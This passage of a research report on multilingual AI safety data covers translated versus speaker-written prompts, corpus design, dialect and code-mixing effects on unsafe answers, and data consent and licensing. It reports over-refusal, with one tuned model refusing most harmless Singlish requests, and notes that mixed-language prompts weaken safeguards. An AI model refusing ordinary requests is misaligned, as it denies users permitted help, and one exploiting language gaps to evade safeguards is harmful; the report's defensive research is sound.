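Only two of the seven led to a trained model, and in both cases a machine wrote most or all of the training prompts. The table isn't complete. For example, IndoSafety also fine-tuned models on its Indonesian data, but comparing the models before and after training can't show how translated data would have done.

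The literature review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes 16 safety benchmarks by name, but only seven studies under the heading of adapting data to a language, and five of those use translation.

*AfriGuard* shows that data checked by speakers can be useful for training. After SFT on the paper's prompts and answers, the small model Tiny Aya Earth got better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in the African languages, with F1 rising from 75.5% to 86.8%. Its answers to unsafe prompts changed from garbled text that happened to be unhelpful to proper refusals. A second model, which already had extra training on African languages, improved mainly on the English versions of the prompts. Neither model was compared with one trained on unchecked translations, so the results don't show how much the checking helped.

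### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare speaker-written with translated safety data while holding the topics and the number of examples fixed. The nearest evidence comes from LionGuard 2, the Singaporean filter, which learned far more from local comments than from public English datasets. But there were about five times as many local comments as English texts, and the two sets covered different subjects. The filter also learned to recognise harmful text, which is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

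A proper test would use one language, such as Hausa, and one list of several hundred requests, each described by its goal only ("forge a land title", say). It would then train copies of the same model on different versions of that list:

1. English prompts, machine-translated into Hausa.
2. The same translations after speakers have corrected them.
3. Prompts that speakers write in Hausa from the description, without seeing the English.
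4. The same number of prompts on topics that speakers choose themselves.

Comparing the first and second versions would show how much editing helps. Comparing the second and third would show whether natural phrasing matters, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether local topics do. Each version would need the same number of examples, the same share of harmless requests and equally good answers. The language mixtures that Krasnodębska and colleagues compared did not have the same number of examples.

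The translations would also have to be good, because poor ones would give the speakers' prompts an unfair advantage. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes how developers of a Hindi model sent unsafe examples to Google's translation service because language models often refuse to translate them. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 filtered examples from that project did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so poor results from careless translation could easily be mistaken for a weakness of translation itself.

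Other speakers would write the test prompts and grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 15% to 10% would require roughly 700 harmful prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if every model received the same prompts. A team that can collect as much text as the Kazakh one did could produce a test set of this size.

There also seems to be no experiment on how refusals change when a developer adds a general community corpus, such as stories or radio transcripts, with no safety examples in it. In the closest study, Hawkins and colleagues tuned models on harmless data, which often made small models more compliant. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose sharply after tuning in every language except Irish, the least resourced language in the study. But Google's Gemini wrote and translated the tuning examples, and nobody knows whether text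 that people wrote for each other would have the same effect. A useful test would compare such text with an equal amount of translated text.

### The supply of speakers

The main argument against relying on speakers is that too few can do the work. Writing and grading harmful text takes people who know the language well, understand local politics and slang, and are willing to read abuse for hours. Marivate argues that the shortage of qualified people is now the bottleneck for low-resource languages, because developers can produce new models and benchmarks much faster than speakers can check them. Grading a chatbot's answers for safety or cultural fit is also far more demanding than older annotation tasks. Volunteers tire and drop out, and large online campaigns tend to attract people who live abroad or have good internet access instead of those most affected.

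His figures show how few languages are covered. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some form of speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark, and 20 have a regional language model. One large Southeast Asian collection covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages, and benchmarks in the Americas cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000.

These counts of languages in datasets don't measure how many people could do the work. Yoruba has about 47 million speakers, so a shortage of Yoruba annotators must come from a lack of pay, training or interest. Marivate similarly calls the problem structural, though he acknowledges that his evidence is strongest for Africa. A shortage of annotators would be much harder to fix for a language with a few hundred elderly speakers.

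Generated data already covers many more languages than speaker-written data. The rate of successful attacks in Basque fell from 22.0% to 4.9% for Llama and from 22.1% to zero for Apertus after the models were trained on MSafeTemp, although the training data contained no Basque. If these reductions also held for requests written by Basque speakers, it would be hard to justify paying people to write thousands of harmful prompts in every language.

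A project may not need thousands of examples. Cohere's training data grew from 100 prompts per language. Aziz and colleagues recalibrated models with 64 examples in the target language, and MPO used 100 translated pairs. At 15 prompts an hour, one speaker could write 100 in a day. Speakers' limited time may be best spent writing these prompts and writing and grading the test set. Marivate suggests using item response theory to choose test items, so that people grade only the ones that best separate good models from bad. Someone has to label an initial batch first.

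Generated data is also least reliable in languages where annotators are hardest to find. Most of the poor examples in SEA-Guard's generated data were in Burmese, which has tens of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online. In a language with far fewer speakers and much less text, a generator would probably make more such mistakes, and fewer people would be available to catch them.

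## Which speakers, dialects and kinds of text a corpus represents

A project that finds enough speakers still has to decide whose language to collect, and from which situations. Radio news and a teenager's private messages can both be in Yoruba, but a model trained only on the news may not recognise danger in the messages. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text and speech, dealt with this problem long before chatbots existed.

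### How corpus linguists define representativeness

The usual starting point is Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*. On this account, a corpus is representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variation in a population of texts. Anyone building one should work in this order:

1. Define the population, meaning exactly which texts count and which don't.
2. List the kinds of text in it, such as news reports, sermons, letters and conversations.
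3. Sample within each kind, ideally at random from a list of everything that qualifies.
4. Check that the sample also covers the linguistic variation, because words and constructions occur at different rates in different kinds of text.

A larger corpus can't make up for a missing kind of text, though builders tend to worry about size first. Suppose, using invented figures, that "I" makes up 6% of the words in conversations and 0.5% of the words in news. In a corpus that is nine-tenths news and one-tenth conversation, "I" would make up about 1% of the words, and adding ten times as much text in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

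The Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus of British English comes close to the ideal. Its compilers set out to represent everything published in the United Kingdom in 1961. They had near-complete lists of that year's books and periodicals, and they sampled from fifteen categories of text.

No such list exists for speech. A paper by Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992), reprinted in the Lancaster University teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, distinguishes the language people produce from the language they receive. A newspaper has few writers and many readers, while a private conversation has few speakers and few listeners. They argue that a general corpus should still include a lot of private conversation, because people hear and produce so much of it, whereas most people rarely write anything long. They also accept that nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a community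 says.

A corpus for safety work should represent what speakers type or say to a chatbot, much of which is probably short, informal and private. A company's own chat logs are the closest thing to a complete list of these messages, but in a language its model handles badly, the logs come only from people who kept using it anyway.

### What web crawls collect instead

Developers collect most multilingual training text by downloading a large part of the web, running a program that guesses the language of each page, and keeping the pages labelled as the language they want. They don't first define a population that the text should represent, so nobody can say how well it does so.

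Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, ran the best-known check of such data. Volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. In three of the datasets each line was a sentence paired with its translation, and the translation had to be right too. The share of correct lines was:

| Dataset | Type | Every language counted equally | Weighted by number of sentences |
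|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translation pairs | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | Translation pairs | 24% | 51% |
| ParaCrawl | Translation pairs | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | Single language | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | Single language | 87% | 99% |

The two averages differ because the large languages supply most of the lines in mC4. A developer who drew lines from it at random would find 93% of them acceptable and might stop checking, even though the small languages were much worse. In 15 of the 205 collections, the sample didn't contain a single correct sentence. The figures are rough because the volunteers deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages and some of them judged languages they didn't speak. The datasets date from around 2020, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

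Language labels have since improved for many languages, but a small language is still hard to tell apart from a larger, similar one. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that, in manually inspected samples, more than 97% of the texts were in the right language for most of the languages checked. For Asturian the figure was only 69%, and most of the remaining texts were in Spanish or a related minority language.

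In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than 80 annotators label web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight language identifiers on it. They found that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web pages for many languages. One likely reason is that, for most small languages, the only text available for training an identifier is religious. True accuracy may be even lower than they measured, because they used existing identifiers to find candidate pages and would have missed pages that none of them recognised.

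A language identifier trained on scripture also tends to find scripture. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note this bias in GlotLID, which covers about 1,900 languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used GlotLID to build a 20-terabyte training set from almost 100 web crawls. In 70% of the set's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. GlotLID's bias may explain some of this, but there is often little else online in these languages. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make translations easy to line up, which helps in building translation systems.

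Other sources are narrow too. The Guinea-Bissau Creole text collected for *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) includes 29,876 Bible verses, about 7,100 passages from Jehovah's Witness publications, and a dictionary. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) lists the most frequent phrases in its data for smaller languages. These include "Jehovah" in Ewe and "God" in Tok Pisin, but also "soccer betting" in Javanese and "jackpot party slots" in Khmer, which look like gambling spam.

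Wikipedia is more varied, but speakers didn't necessarily write it from scratch. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 106 Swahili articles and flagged 44 (41.5%) as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages. The check identified bots by their usernames, and editors can correct the translation tool's output, so a flagged article isn't necessarily a bad one. Still, a good part of Swahili Wikipedia may reflect the topics and phrasing of other language editions.

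Nobody seems to have traced a particular safety failure to training data dominated by scripture and encyclopedia articles, but such data could plausibly cause one. A model can learn words for killing and stealing from the Bible, but it is less likely to learn how people talk about an overdose or a mobile-money scam. The Jehovah's Witness magazines help a little, since they use more informal language and discuss money, relationships and technology. Cleaning can also remove some of the most relevant text. The mC4 filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words", which probably removed some abusive text and some descriptions of abuse.

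### Three collections made for their languages

Teams that work with speakers can choose what to include. Three recent African projects chose carefully, and each still left out much of the language that a safety team would need:

| Languages | Size | Main sources | Removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo (Kenya) | 30,000 sentences each | Sentences written by speakers, recorded conversations | Words from other languages |
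| Twi, Ga, Fante, Kusaal and Ewe (Ghana) | 41,513 translated sentences in total | Wikipedia, stories, schoolbooks, religious and official texts | Mixed languages and dialects, slang, sentences that open with a pronoun |
| Yoruba (Nigeria) | 24,905 sentences | News, short stories, newly written sentences | Offensive wording, foreign names |

The Kenyan project is the closest to everyday speech. Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues (2025), in *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora*, asked speakers to write sentences or record conversations, which the team transcribed and translated into Swahili. The contributors were people the project's language leads knew and trusted. This protects quality, but such a group may include few people from other areas, ages or backgrounds.

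During transcription, the team replaced any word that came from another language. Kidaw'ida has about half a million speakers, and Swahili words are rapidly displacing its own in daily conversation. Mbogho and colleagues see this as a threat, so removing Swahili makes sense if the aim is to preserve the language. But the corpus therefore records a purer Kidaw'ida than many people now speak, and presumably purer than they would type to a chatbot.

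For the Ghanaian collection in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026) kept 41,513 of 90,000 candidate sentences. They report a rejection rate of 32.1%, but their counts put it at 54%. About 14,800 of the rejected sentences mixed languages, 5,000 mixed dialects of Ewe, and 3,000 contained urban slang in Ga, together making up a quarter of all candidates.

The team also excluded sentences that started with a pronoun or had fewer than four words. The first rule would exclude "I want to die" and the second would exclude "Help me". The team didn't apply the pronoun rule perfectly, since the English side of its published Twi example begins with "They". Still, the collection has hardly any sentences that open with "I" or "you", which is unusual for text that Gyamfi and colleagues describe as 55% conversational.

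These rules suited the corpus's purpose, machine translation. A translation model trained on the filtered data scored 15% higher on a standard measure than one trained on the unfiltered data. They become a problem when someone reuses the corpus to represent how Ghanaians talk.

The Yoruba corpus is a set of sentences for volunteers to read aloud, which yielded 42 hours of recordings. In *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus*, Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues (2026) wanted an alternative to the religious translations that dominate Yoruba data. They adapted roughly 11,000 sentences from news collections and wrote most of the rest themselves, often starting from short stories. They then replaced offensive and religiously divisive terms with more neutral language, and swapped many names for Yoruba ones, such as Oyo for Kaduna. They call the result prose about "a lightly fictionalised Nigeria". Because they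 deliberately removed offensive terms, the corpus would be a poor source of the insults that a filter needs to recognise.

### Why an ordinary sample contains so little danger

Even a perfectly representative corpus would teach a model little about danger, because dangerous subjects are rare in ordinary speech. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 concerns self-harm. A random sample of 30,000 sentences would then contain about three:

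30,000 × 1/10,000 = 3

If about one sentence in 10,000 were a relevant example, a corpus of 30,000 sentences, roughly what the Kenyan project gathered for each language in a year, would have a 5% chance of containing none. Collecting 300 examples this way would take about 3 million sentences. If speakers wrote the examples directly, at 15 an hour, it would take 20 hours.

Random samples are just as unhelpful for testing. If a model gave harmful answers to 30% of messages about self-harm and 1% of all others, it would give about 300 harmful answers to 30,000 random messages, only one of which would be to a message about self-harm. Its overall rate would be 1.003%, which looks the same as that of a model with no special weakness. A tester who instead used 300 messages about self-harm would see about 90 harmful answers and could estimate the rate at 30%, give or take 5 points.

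Safety data therefore has to contain far more danger than real life does. This is compatible with Biber's approach, which treats covering every kind of text and matching how common each kind is as separate decisions. The builder only has to record which category each sentence belongs to. Anyone who wants to know how often the model fails in ordinary use can then weight the categories by their real shares:

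overall rate = Σ (real share of the category) × (failure rate in the category)

A corpus that adds harmful examples also needs ordinary language. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Southeast Asian model to handle Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore. They turned toxic and harmless comments from local forums into requests and had GPT-4o write refusals to the toxic ones.

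Some versions then went through preference training, with either DPO or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). DPO needs pairs of answers, and the harmless requests had only one answer each, so it could use only the toxic requests. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it could use both kinds of request.

| Training | Toxic requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
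| None | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, toxic requests only | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO, toxic requests only | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO, toxic requests only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO, both kinds | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same method. Adding harmless Singlish to the preference data cut the model's refusals of harmless requests from almost a third to 1%. A community that collects only harmful prompts could end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests written in its everyday speech.

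Lim and colleagues report that their method cut toxicity by 99%, but in their results the share of toxic requests that got a toxic answer fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure seems to come from the refusal rate.

The 83% figure may nevertheless be an underestimate of how well the method works. If the model refused 99.6% of the toxic requests, it gave toxic answers to at most 0.4%. The classifier must therefore have flagged many refusals as toxic, perhaps because they repeated the user's words. The test requests came from the same forums and templates as the training data, so results on other Singlish could be worse.

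### Standards, spelling and mixed speech

Everyone who builds a corpus chooses which varieties of a language to include, even if only by accepting whatever the sources use. Túbòsún and colleagues aimed for the standard Yoruba of Nigerian broadcasting, and say their corpus doesn't represent regional speech or the Yoruba of Benin and Togo. Gyamfi and colleagues chose the share of each dialect in their Twi data, with 60% Asante, 30% Akuapem and 10% Bono. This serves Bono speakers better than an all-Asante corpus would, but only about 1,500 of the 14,875 sentences are in Bono.

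In some languages, people disagree about where one variety ends and the next begins. The annotators for *CommonLID* gave conflicting labels to only 3.2% of the lines that more than one person had read, and well over half of those conflicts were between two labels for Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. The same line can be valid in both, so even careful annotators can disagree.

Automatic tools handle these cases worse than people do. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a program to remove stray English lines, they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because the program mistook too many of their lines for English. A crawler that relied on such a program would delete Nigerian Pidgin text without recording that it had done so.

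Confidence cutoffs probably have a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues found that models learned Swahili best when trained without almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili, with those that had the lowest confidence scores removed first. Most of the discarded text was presumably noise. But messages that switch between Swahili and English, or use a local dialect, are also hard to identify, so a cutoff is more likely to remove them.

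Spelling also varies. Standard Yoruba marks the tone of each syllable and puts dots under some letters, but most people leave the marks out online because their keyboards don't offer them. A model trained on fully marked text will therefore receive prompts that are spelled differently from its training data.

Careful editors also disagree about tone marks and dots. Túbòsún and colleagues compared 1,112 of their sentences with the published news collections they had adapted, and 34% differed in at least one mark or dot. In more than 60% of lines, some accented letters were also encoded inconsistently, so they looked identical on screen but software read them as different characters. The team has since corrected this, but in an uncorrected corpus the same word could reach the model as two different strings.

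Language models could in principle generate the missing speech. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tried this in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers. All of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts were identifiable as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe texts were identifiable as Fongbe. Many of the Fongbe texts included sentences in French or English.

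The language identifier GlotLID recognised 100% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Fongbe texts when the prompt imposed strict rules, such as a ban on other languages, but only 12% of its dialogues. Some of the rejected dialogues may have been real Fongbe that didn't resemble scripture. But only 36% of the dialogues contained any tone marks, which suggests that many were poor. Dialogue was the model's weakest kind of text, and it is the kind that safety data needs most.

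### Where researchers have measured the effect on safety

The most direct comparison of varieties comes from Indonesia. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, put the same 500 harmful prompts into formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Some cover local matters such as separatism, the national ideology and supernatural practices. Native speakers checked every version. The share of unsafe answers for seven of the ten models was:

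| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | not tested |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
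| Sailor2-8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | not tested |

Colloquial wording made most models slightly less safe. The rate of unsafe responses rose in eight of the ten models, stayed the same in Llama and fell in Sailor2. Leaving out Sailor2, the average rise was about 2 percentage points, or 11 prompts out of 500. For most models, the change could be chance. The real effect may also be larger, because GPT-4o drafted the colloquial prompts before speakers edited them, and the wording may be milder than real slang.

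The regional languages made a larger difference, but they are separate languages, not dialects of Indonesian. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, was more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asia, was least safe in formal Indonesian, so a regional model isn't always weakest in the less standard variety. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

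Averages also don't show which prompts fail. For pairs of varieties, Azmi and colleagues counted the prompts that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the two. On average, only 53% of those prompts failed in both varieties for Sailor2, and only 34% for SahabatAI. Some of the mismatch comes from randomness in the models' answers, but a developer who tested only formal Indonesian would still miss many prompts that get unsafe answers in another variety.

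Training carried over better than these gaps might suggest. The team tuned Sailor2 on 2,014 other prompts from the same collection, all in formal Indonesian, with safe answers from GPT-4o. Unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts fell in every variety tested:

| Variety | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 | 83% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 | 82% |
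| Javanese | 196 | 45 | 77% |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 | 75% |

Scores on Indonesian knowledge tests hardly changed, although the study didn't check whether the model began refusing harmless requests. If this result holds elsewhere, a project with little money could write its training data in the standard variety and have its remaining speakers write tests in the other varieties. Indonesian may be a favourable case because it is related to both regional languages and has far more text than most low-resource languages.

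Mixing languages can also weaken safeguards. In the *Qorǵau* tests from Kazakhstan, where many people combine Kazakh and Russian, Llama-3.1-70B was less safe on mixed questions than on questions in either language alone. The PolyGuard filter also did somewhat worse on mixed prompts. The Kenyan and Ghanaian teams removed mixed-language speech from their corpora.

The Singlish study shows that local data can change how a model handles the dialect, much as local comments did for the LionGuard 2 filter. It doesn't measure the gap between Singlish and standard English, because Lim and colleagues didn't test the same requests in both. The untrained model gave toxic answers to half of the toxic Singlish requests and to 19.5% of prompts in a separate English test, but the two sets differ in content as well as dialect.

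None of these studies tested Bono Twi, regional Yoruba or the Gheg dialect of Albanian. The worry about such varieties comes mostly from how models do at other tasks. Túbòsún and colleagues, for example, trained a simple program on an existing Yoruba news collection to restore missing tone marks. It got 84.7% of words right on text from the same collection, but 78.1% on sentences the team had written. So even within standard Yoruba, a change in the kind of text lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

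A fall in accuracy is weak evidence about safety, since a model that understands a dialect less well may also be less able to give harmful help. With little effort, a team could test safety directly by taking an existing set of harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts, removing the tone marks and dots that most people omit when typing, and checking whether the model's refusals change.

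## Consent, ownership and licences in community data collection

The private, informal speech that safety work needs is also the hardest kind to collect fairly. A person who hands over a voice message about a family quarrel takes a risk that a journalist doesn't, because the journalist's article is already public. A project that collects such private material has to settle what the speakers are agreeing to and who may use the resulting data.

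### What a contributor agrees to

Consent normally means that people know how their data will be used, agree freely and can change their minds. Once data is used to train a model, the consequences are hard to predict and even harder to undo.

Togo's government is collecting speech and translations in the country's languages. Competitions will use the data to build speech recognition, speech synthesis and machine translation, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). A woman who reads sentences aloud so that her neighbours can use a clinic's services in Ewe may not realise that her recordings could also help to build a synthetic voice. Other uses don't exist yet when a project collects its data. A consent form for "AI research" covers nearly all of them but tells her very little. A narrower form tells her more, but the project then has to ask her again before each new use. To do that it must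 keep her contact details, which makes her easier to identify if the records leak.

Withdrawal also has limits, because a project can delete a recording from its own files but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and deletion doesn't change a model already trained on the recording. The only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which no developer is likely to do for one person. *Every Language Matters*, from the United Nations Development Programme, reports that Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers, publishes new data every three months under CC0, a copyright waiver, and has had more than 2 million downloads. A volunteer who changes her mind can at best stay out of future releases. A project could reduce the problem by holding recordings for a month before releasing them and telling contributors plainly that they can't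 fully withdraw after that.

### Individual consent and collective authority

A project that collects stories or traditional knowledge needs permission from both the individual contributor and the community, because some material doesn't belong to one person. An elder may be happy to record a story that her whole clan regards as its own. Her consent covers the recording of her voice, but it doesn't settle whether the clan's story should go into a commercial chatbot. A village council can approve a project, but it can't consent on behalf of any particular villager.

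In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, the lawyer Melissa Omino explains that whoever makes a recording owns the copyright in it. When a researcher records a village's stories, copyright law therefore usually lets the researcher, rather than the storytellers or the village, decide who may use the recordings. A contract can change this.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance are an attempt to correct this. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026, *Vavanagi*). Broadly, a people should benefit from data about them and control how others use it. Whoever holds the data should answer to them and put their rights and wellbeing first. CARE isn't a licence, so it sets no fee and doesn't ban any specific use.

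The principle of community control doesn't specify who exercises it. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers, many of whom already belong to the same community groups. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no single body can speak for all of them. In a language of that size, community control will usually mean control by an organisation that claims to represent the speakers. Members of a community can also disagree, and a council of elders may not share the concerns of the teenagers whose messages a safety team wants to collect.

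### Who may use the data, who pays and who decides

Three licences turn ideas like these into terms that a user has to accept:

| | Who may use the data | Who must pay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Users that the people concerned approve | Not specified, but the people should benefit | The people the data comes from |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Users who accept the guardians' terms | Users return benefits to the community | Māori guardians of the data |
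| Nwulite Obodo licence | Users in developing countries freely, others after payment | Users outside developing countries | Whoever provides the dataset |
| Esethu licence | Non-commercial users freely, businesses on request | Businesses that aren't African | The organisations that curate the dataset |

The Kaitiakitanga licence comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, and takes its name from the Māori word for guardianship. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes its two principles as guardianship of the data and returning benefits to the community. A guardian holds the data on behalf of the people it came from and shouldn't treat it as property to sell. Te Hiku Media argued that simply making its data open would help others colonise Māori digitally.

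The Nwulite Obodo licence takes its name from the Igbo for raising or developing a community. Omino, who directs the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, designed it with Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria. Both object to open licences that treat a student in Nairobi and a multinational company alike. Under their licence, someone in Brazil can use a dataset for free, while a rich technology company has to negotiate. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, users in developing countries must share modified versions under the same licence, and only with other developing countries. Users elsewhere must pay royalties or provide some other benefit before they start.

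The licence's permission is irrevocable for users who follow its rules, so a contributor who later objects can't stop them from using the data. According to CIPIT's summary, the licence also restricts commercial use to markets outside Africa and developing regions. Read literally, that would stop a Kenyan company from selling a Dholuo product to Kenyans, which seems to conflict with the licence's purpose. A company should check the licence text before relying on the summary.

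The licence comes with a "split sheet", on which contributors record who did what and agree on percentages at the start. This is a simple way to prevent disputes over credit and money, but it only helps the people named on it.

### Esethu's isiXhosa speech corpus

In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tested their licence on a small speech corpus in isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers. Eight people recorded ten hours of articles from a government magazine and were paid what the team calls a fair rate. Anyone may use the recordings for research. A business has to request a separate agreement, but it pays nothing if it has its headquarters in an African country or if its largest shareholding is African.

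All the fees must fund more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties to the agreement choose, another African language. So the eight speakers earn nothing more when a company pays for their recordings, unless the project hires them again. This fits the principle of collective benefit, but contributors should know it before they agree.

It is less clear that isiXhosa speakers control the corpus. Rajab and colleagues write that ownership and licensing remain with the native-speaking communities, but also that the data's curators remain its stewards. The contract extracts they publish cover two organisations and mention no vote or veto for speakers, so those organisations seem to make the decisions in practice.

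The paper also projects that licence fees could expand the corpus from 10 hours to 893 in a year. This doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, which are that monthly income starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. Over a year, that adds up to:

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

At the original cost per hour, 16% of the cost of ten hours buys about 1.6 more hours. The other 881 hours would need other funding or a huge fall in costs. The paper reports no actual licence income, so these figures are not a sound basis for planning a project.

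Even so, training on part of the ten hours cut a speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, although the test covered only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

### Vavanagi, a platform that speakers run

Vavanagi, a platform for translating English sentences into Hula, started inside the community. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language were discussing whether AI could speed up Bible translation, and one member with a technical background built the platform with AI coding tools. The technology has cost less than $20 in total. Olewale and colleagues report that 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, check each translation or send it back with comments. The translations include loanwords from Tok Pisin and mixed speech, which the Kenyan and Ghanaian corpora left out.

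Community members pay for the work themselves. Those in the cities, who often use Hula less, give 10 to 100 kina each to a pool that pays villagers 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole corpus would cost about 1,200 kina, which a few dozen donations could cover. The rate is only two or three US cents a sentence, which may be reasonable for a shared effort to keep a language alive but would be hard to defend if a foreign company were paying.

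Olewale and colleagues also propose a five-level scale of community involvement, based on who starts a project, who designs it, who runs it and who controls the data. It runs from level 1, where outsiders only consult the community, to level 5, where the community does everything. The scale is useful because "community-based" can otherwise mean almost anything. The team places six earlier projects at levels 2 to 4 and its own at level 5, though it is rating itself, and two of its three members work at the University of Melbourne.

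A level 5 project can still lack rules for dealing with outsiders. A single administrator exports the approved translations, and the paper describes neither a licence nor a procedure for answering companies that ask for them. With so few speakers and an active WhatsApp group, the community could probably agree on such rules fairly easily, but this would be much harder for the isiXhosa project.

### Consent to write and read harmful text

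A safety project needs separate consent from people who will write requests for help with suicide or grade a hundred answers about child abuse, because agreeing to translate everyday sentences doesn't cover that work. It should also show them examples of the worst material before they sign up. Marivate describes how developers rely on underpaid workers in Africa and elsewhere to filter toxic text and rate answers, which harms the workers psychologically while the developers take most of the profit.

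Paying per label can undermine an annotator's right to stop. Suppose annotators earn 25 cents a label and plan to do 60 labels in an hour. Someone who becomes distressed and stops after 20 earns $5 instead of $15. If the project pays for the whole hour regardless, they lose no money by stopping. Annotators should also be able to refuse a category altogether, since someone who has lost a relative to suicide may be willing to label scams but not self-harm. Counselling is harder to provide, because a counsellor who speaks the language may be as difficult to find as an annotator. Annotators have to read the prompts even when a model writes them, as in *AfriGuard*.

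Writers may also need protection from people around them. In a small community, neighbours might recognise who wrote an ethnic insult from the phrasing alone. The isiXhosa corpus lists each speaker's age range, gender, education and location, which helps speech research but would be risky for a set of harmful prompts. A safety project could publish only totals for these details. It may also need legal advice, because a Thai speaker who insults the royal family in a training prompt, for example, could be prosecuted.

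Open release also gives attackers access to the data, and the risk varies widely within a dataset. A harmful prompt, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon, contains little that an attacker doesn't already know, and large English collections of such prompts are already public. Preference data is riskier because its harmful answers may contain real instructions. Developers can also train on public test prompts, which makes their models look safer than they are.

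A licence won't deter someone who is planning a crime, so a project with dangerous material has to control access as well. Tarkowski notes that Hugging Face lets the people in charge of a dataset register access requests and monitor use. A sensible compromise would be to publish most of the prompts and refusals, share harmful answers only with researchers who apply, and keep part of the test set private. Outsiders then couldn't fully check results that rely on the private part.

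### Control or wider use

A restrictive licence gives a community some bargaining power, but it may keep the language's data out of the models that most of its speakers use.

One argument for restricting access is that an open licence offers everyone the same terms, but a large company has the computing power and staff to turn the data into a product quickly. Tarkowski argues that such a company can take over a local market before local firms have started, and Okorie points out that communities then pay for products built on their own data. Restriction is also easier to reverse, because a community can loosen a licence that proves too strict but can't take back a corpus that people have already downloaded.

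Supporters of open data can reply that a licence doesn't give a local firm any computing power. If a developer decides that ten hours of speech aren't worth negotiating for, the speakers keep using a chatbot that misunderstands them and gives them unsafe answers. A licence may also be weak in practice, because it is hard to prove that a model trained on a particular corpus, and the terms may not bind developers where the law lets them train on published data without permission. Marivate, who wants communities to own their data, accepts that these arrangements take time and trust and therefore slow growth.

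The case for open data is that any number of people can use it without using it up. The World Bank argues that owners share too little data because it is hard to value and its property rights are vague, so governments should curate and publish it. A standard open licence also avoids separate negotiations. If 50 language communities each had to negotiate with 20 developers, they would need 1,000 agreements. Open data helps safety research too, because anyone can test a model on it without asking the data's owner.

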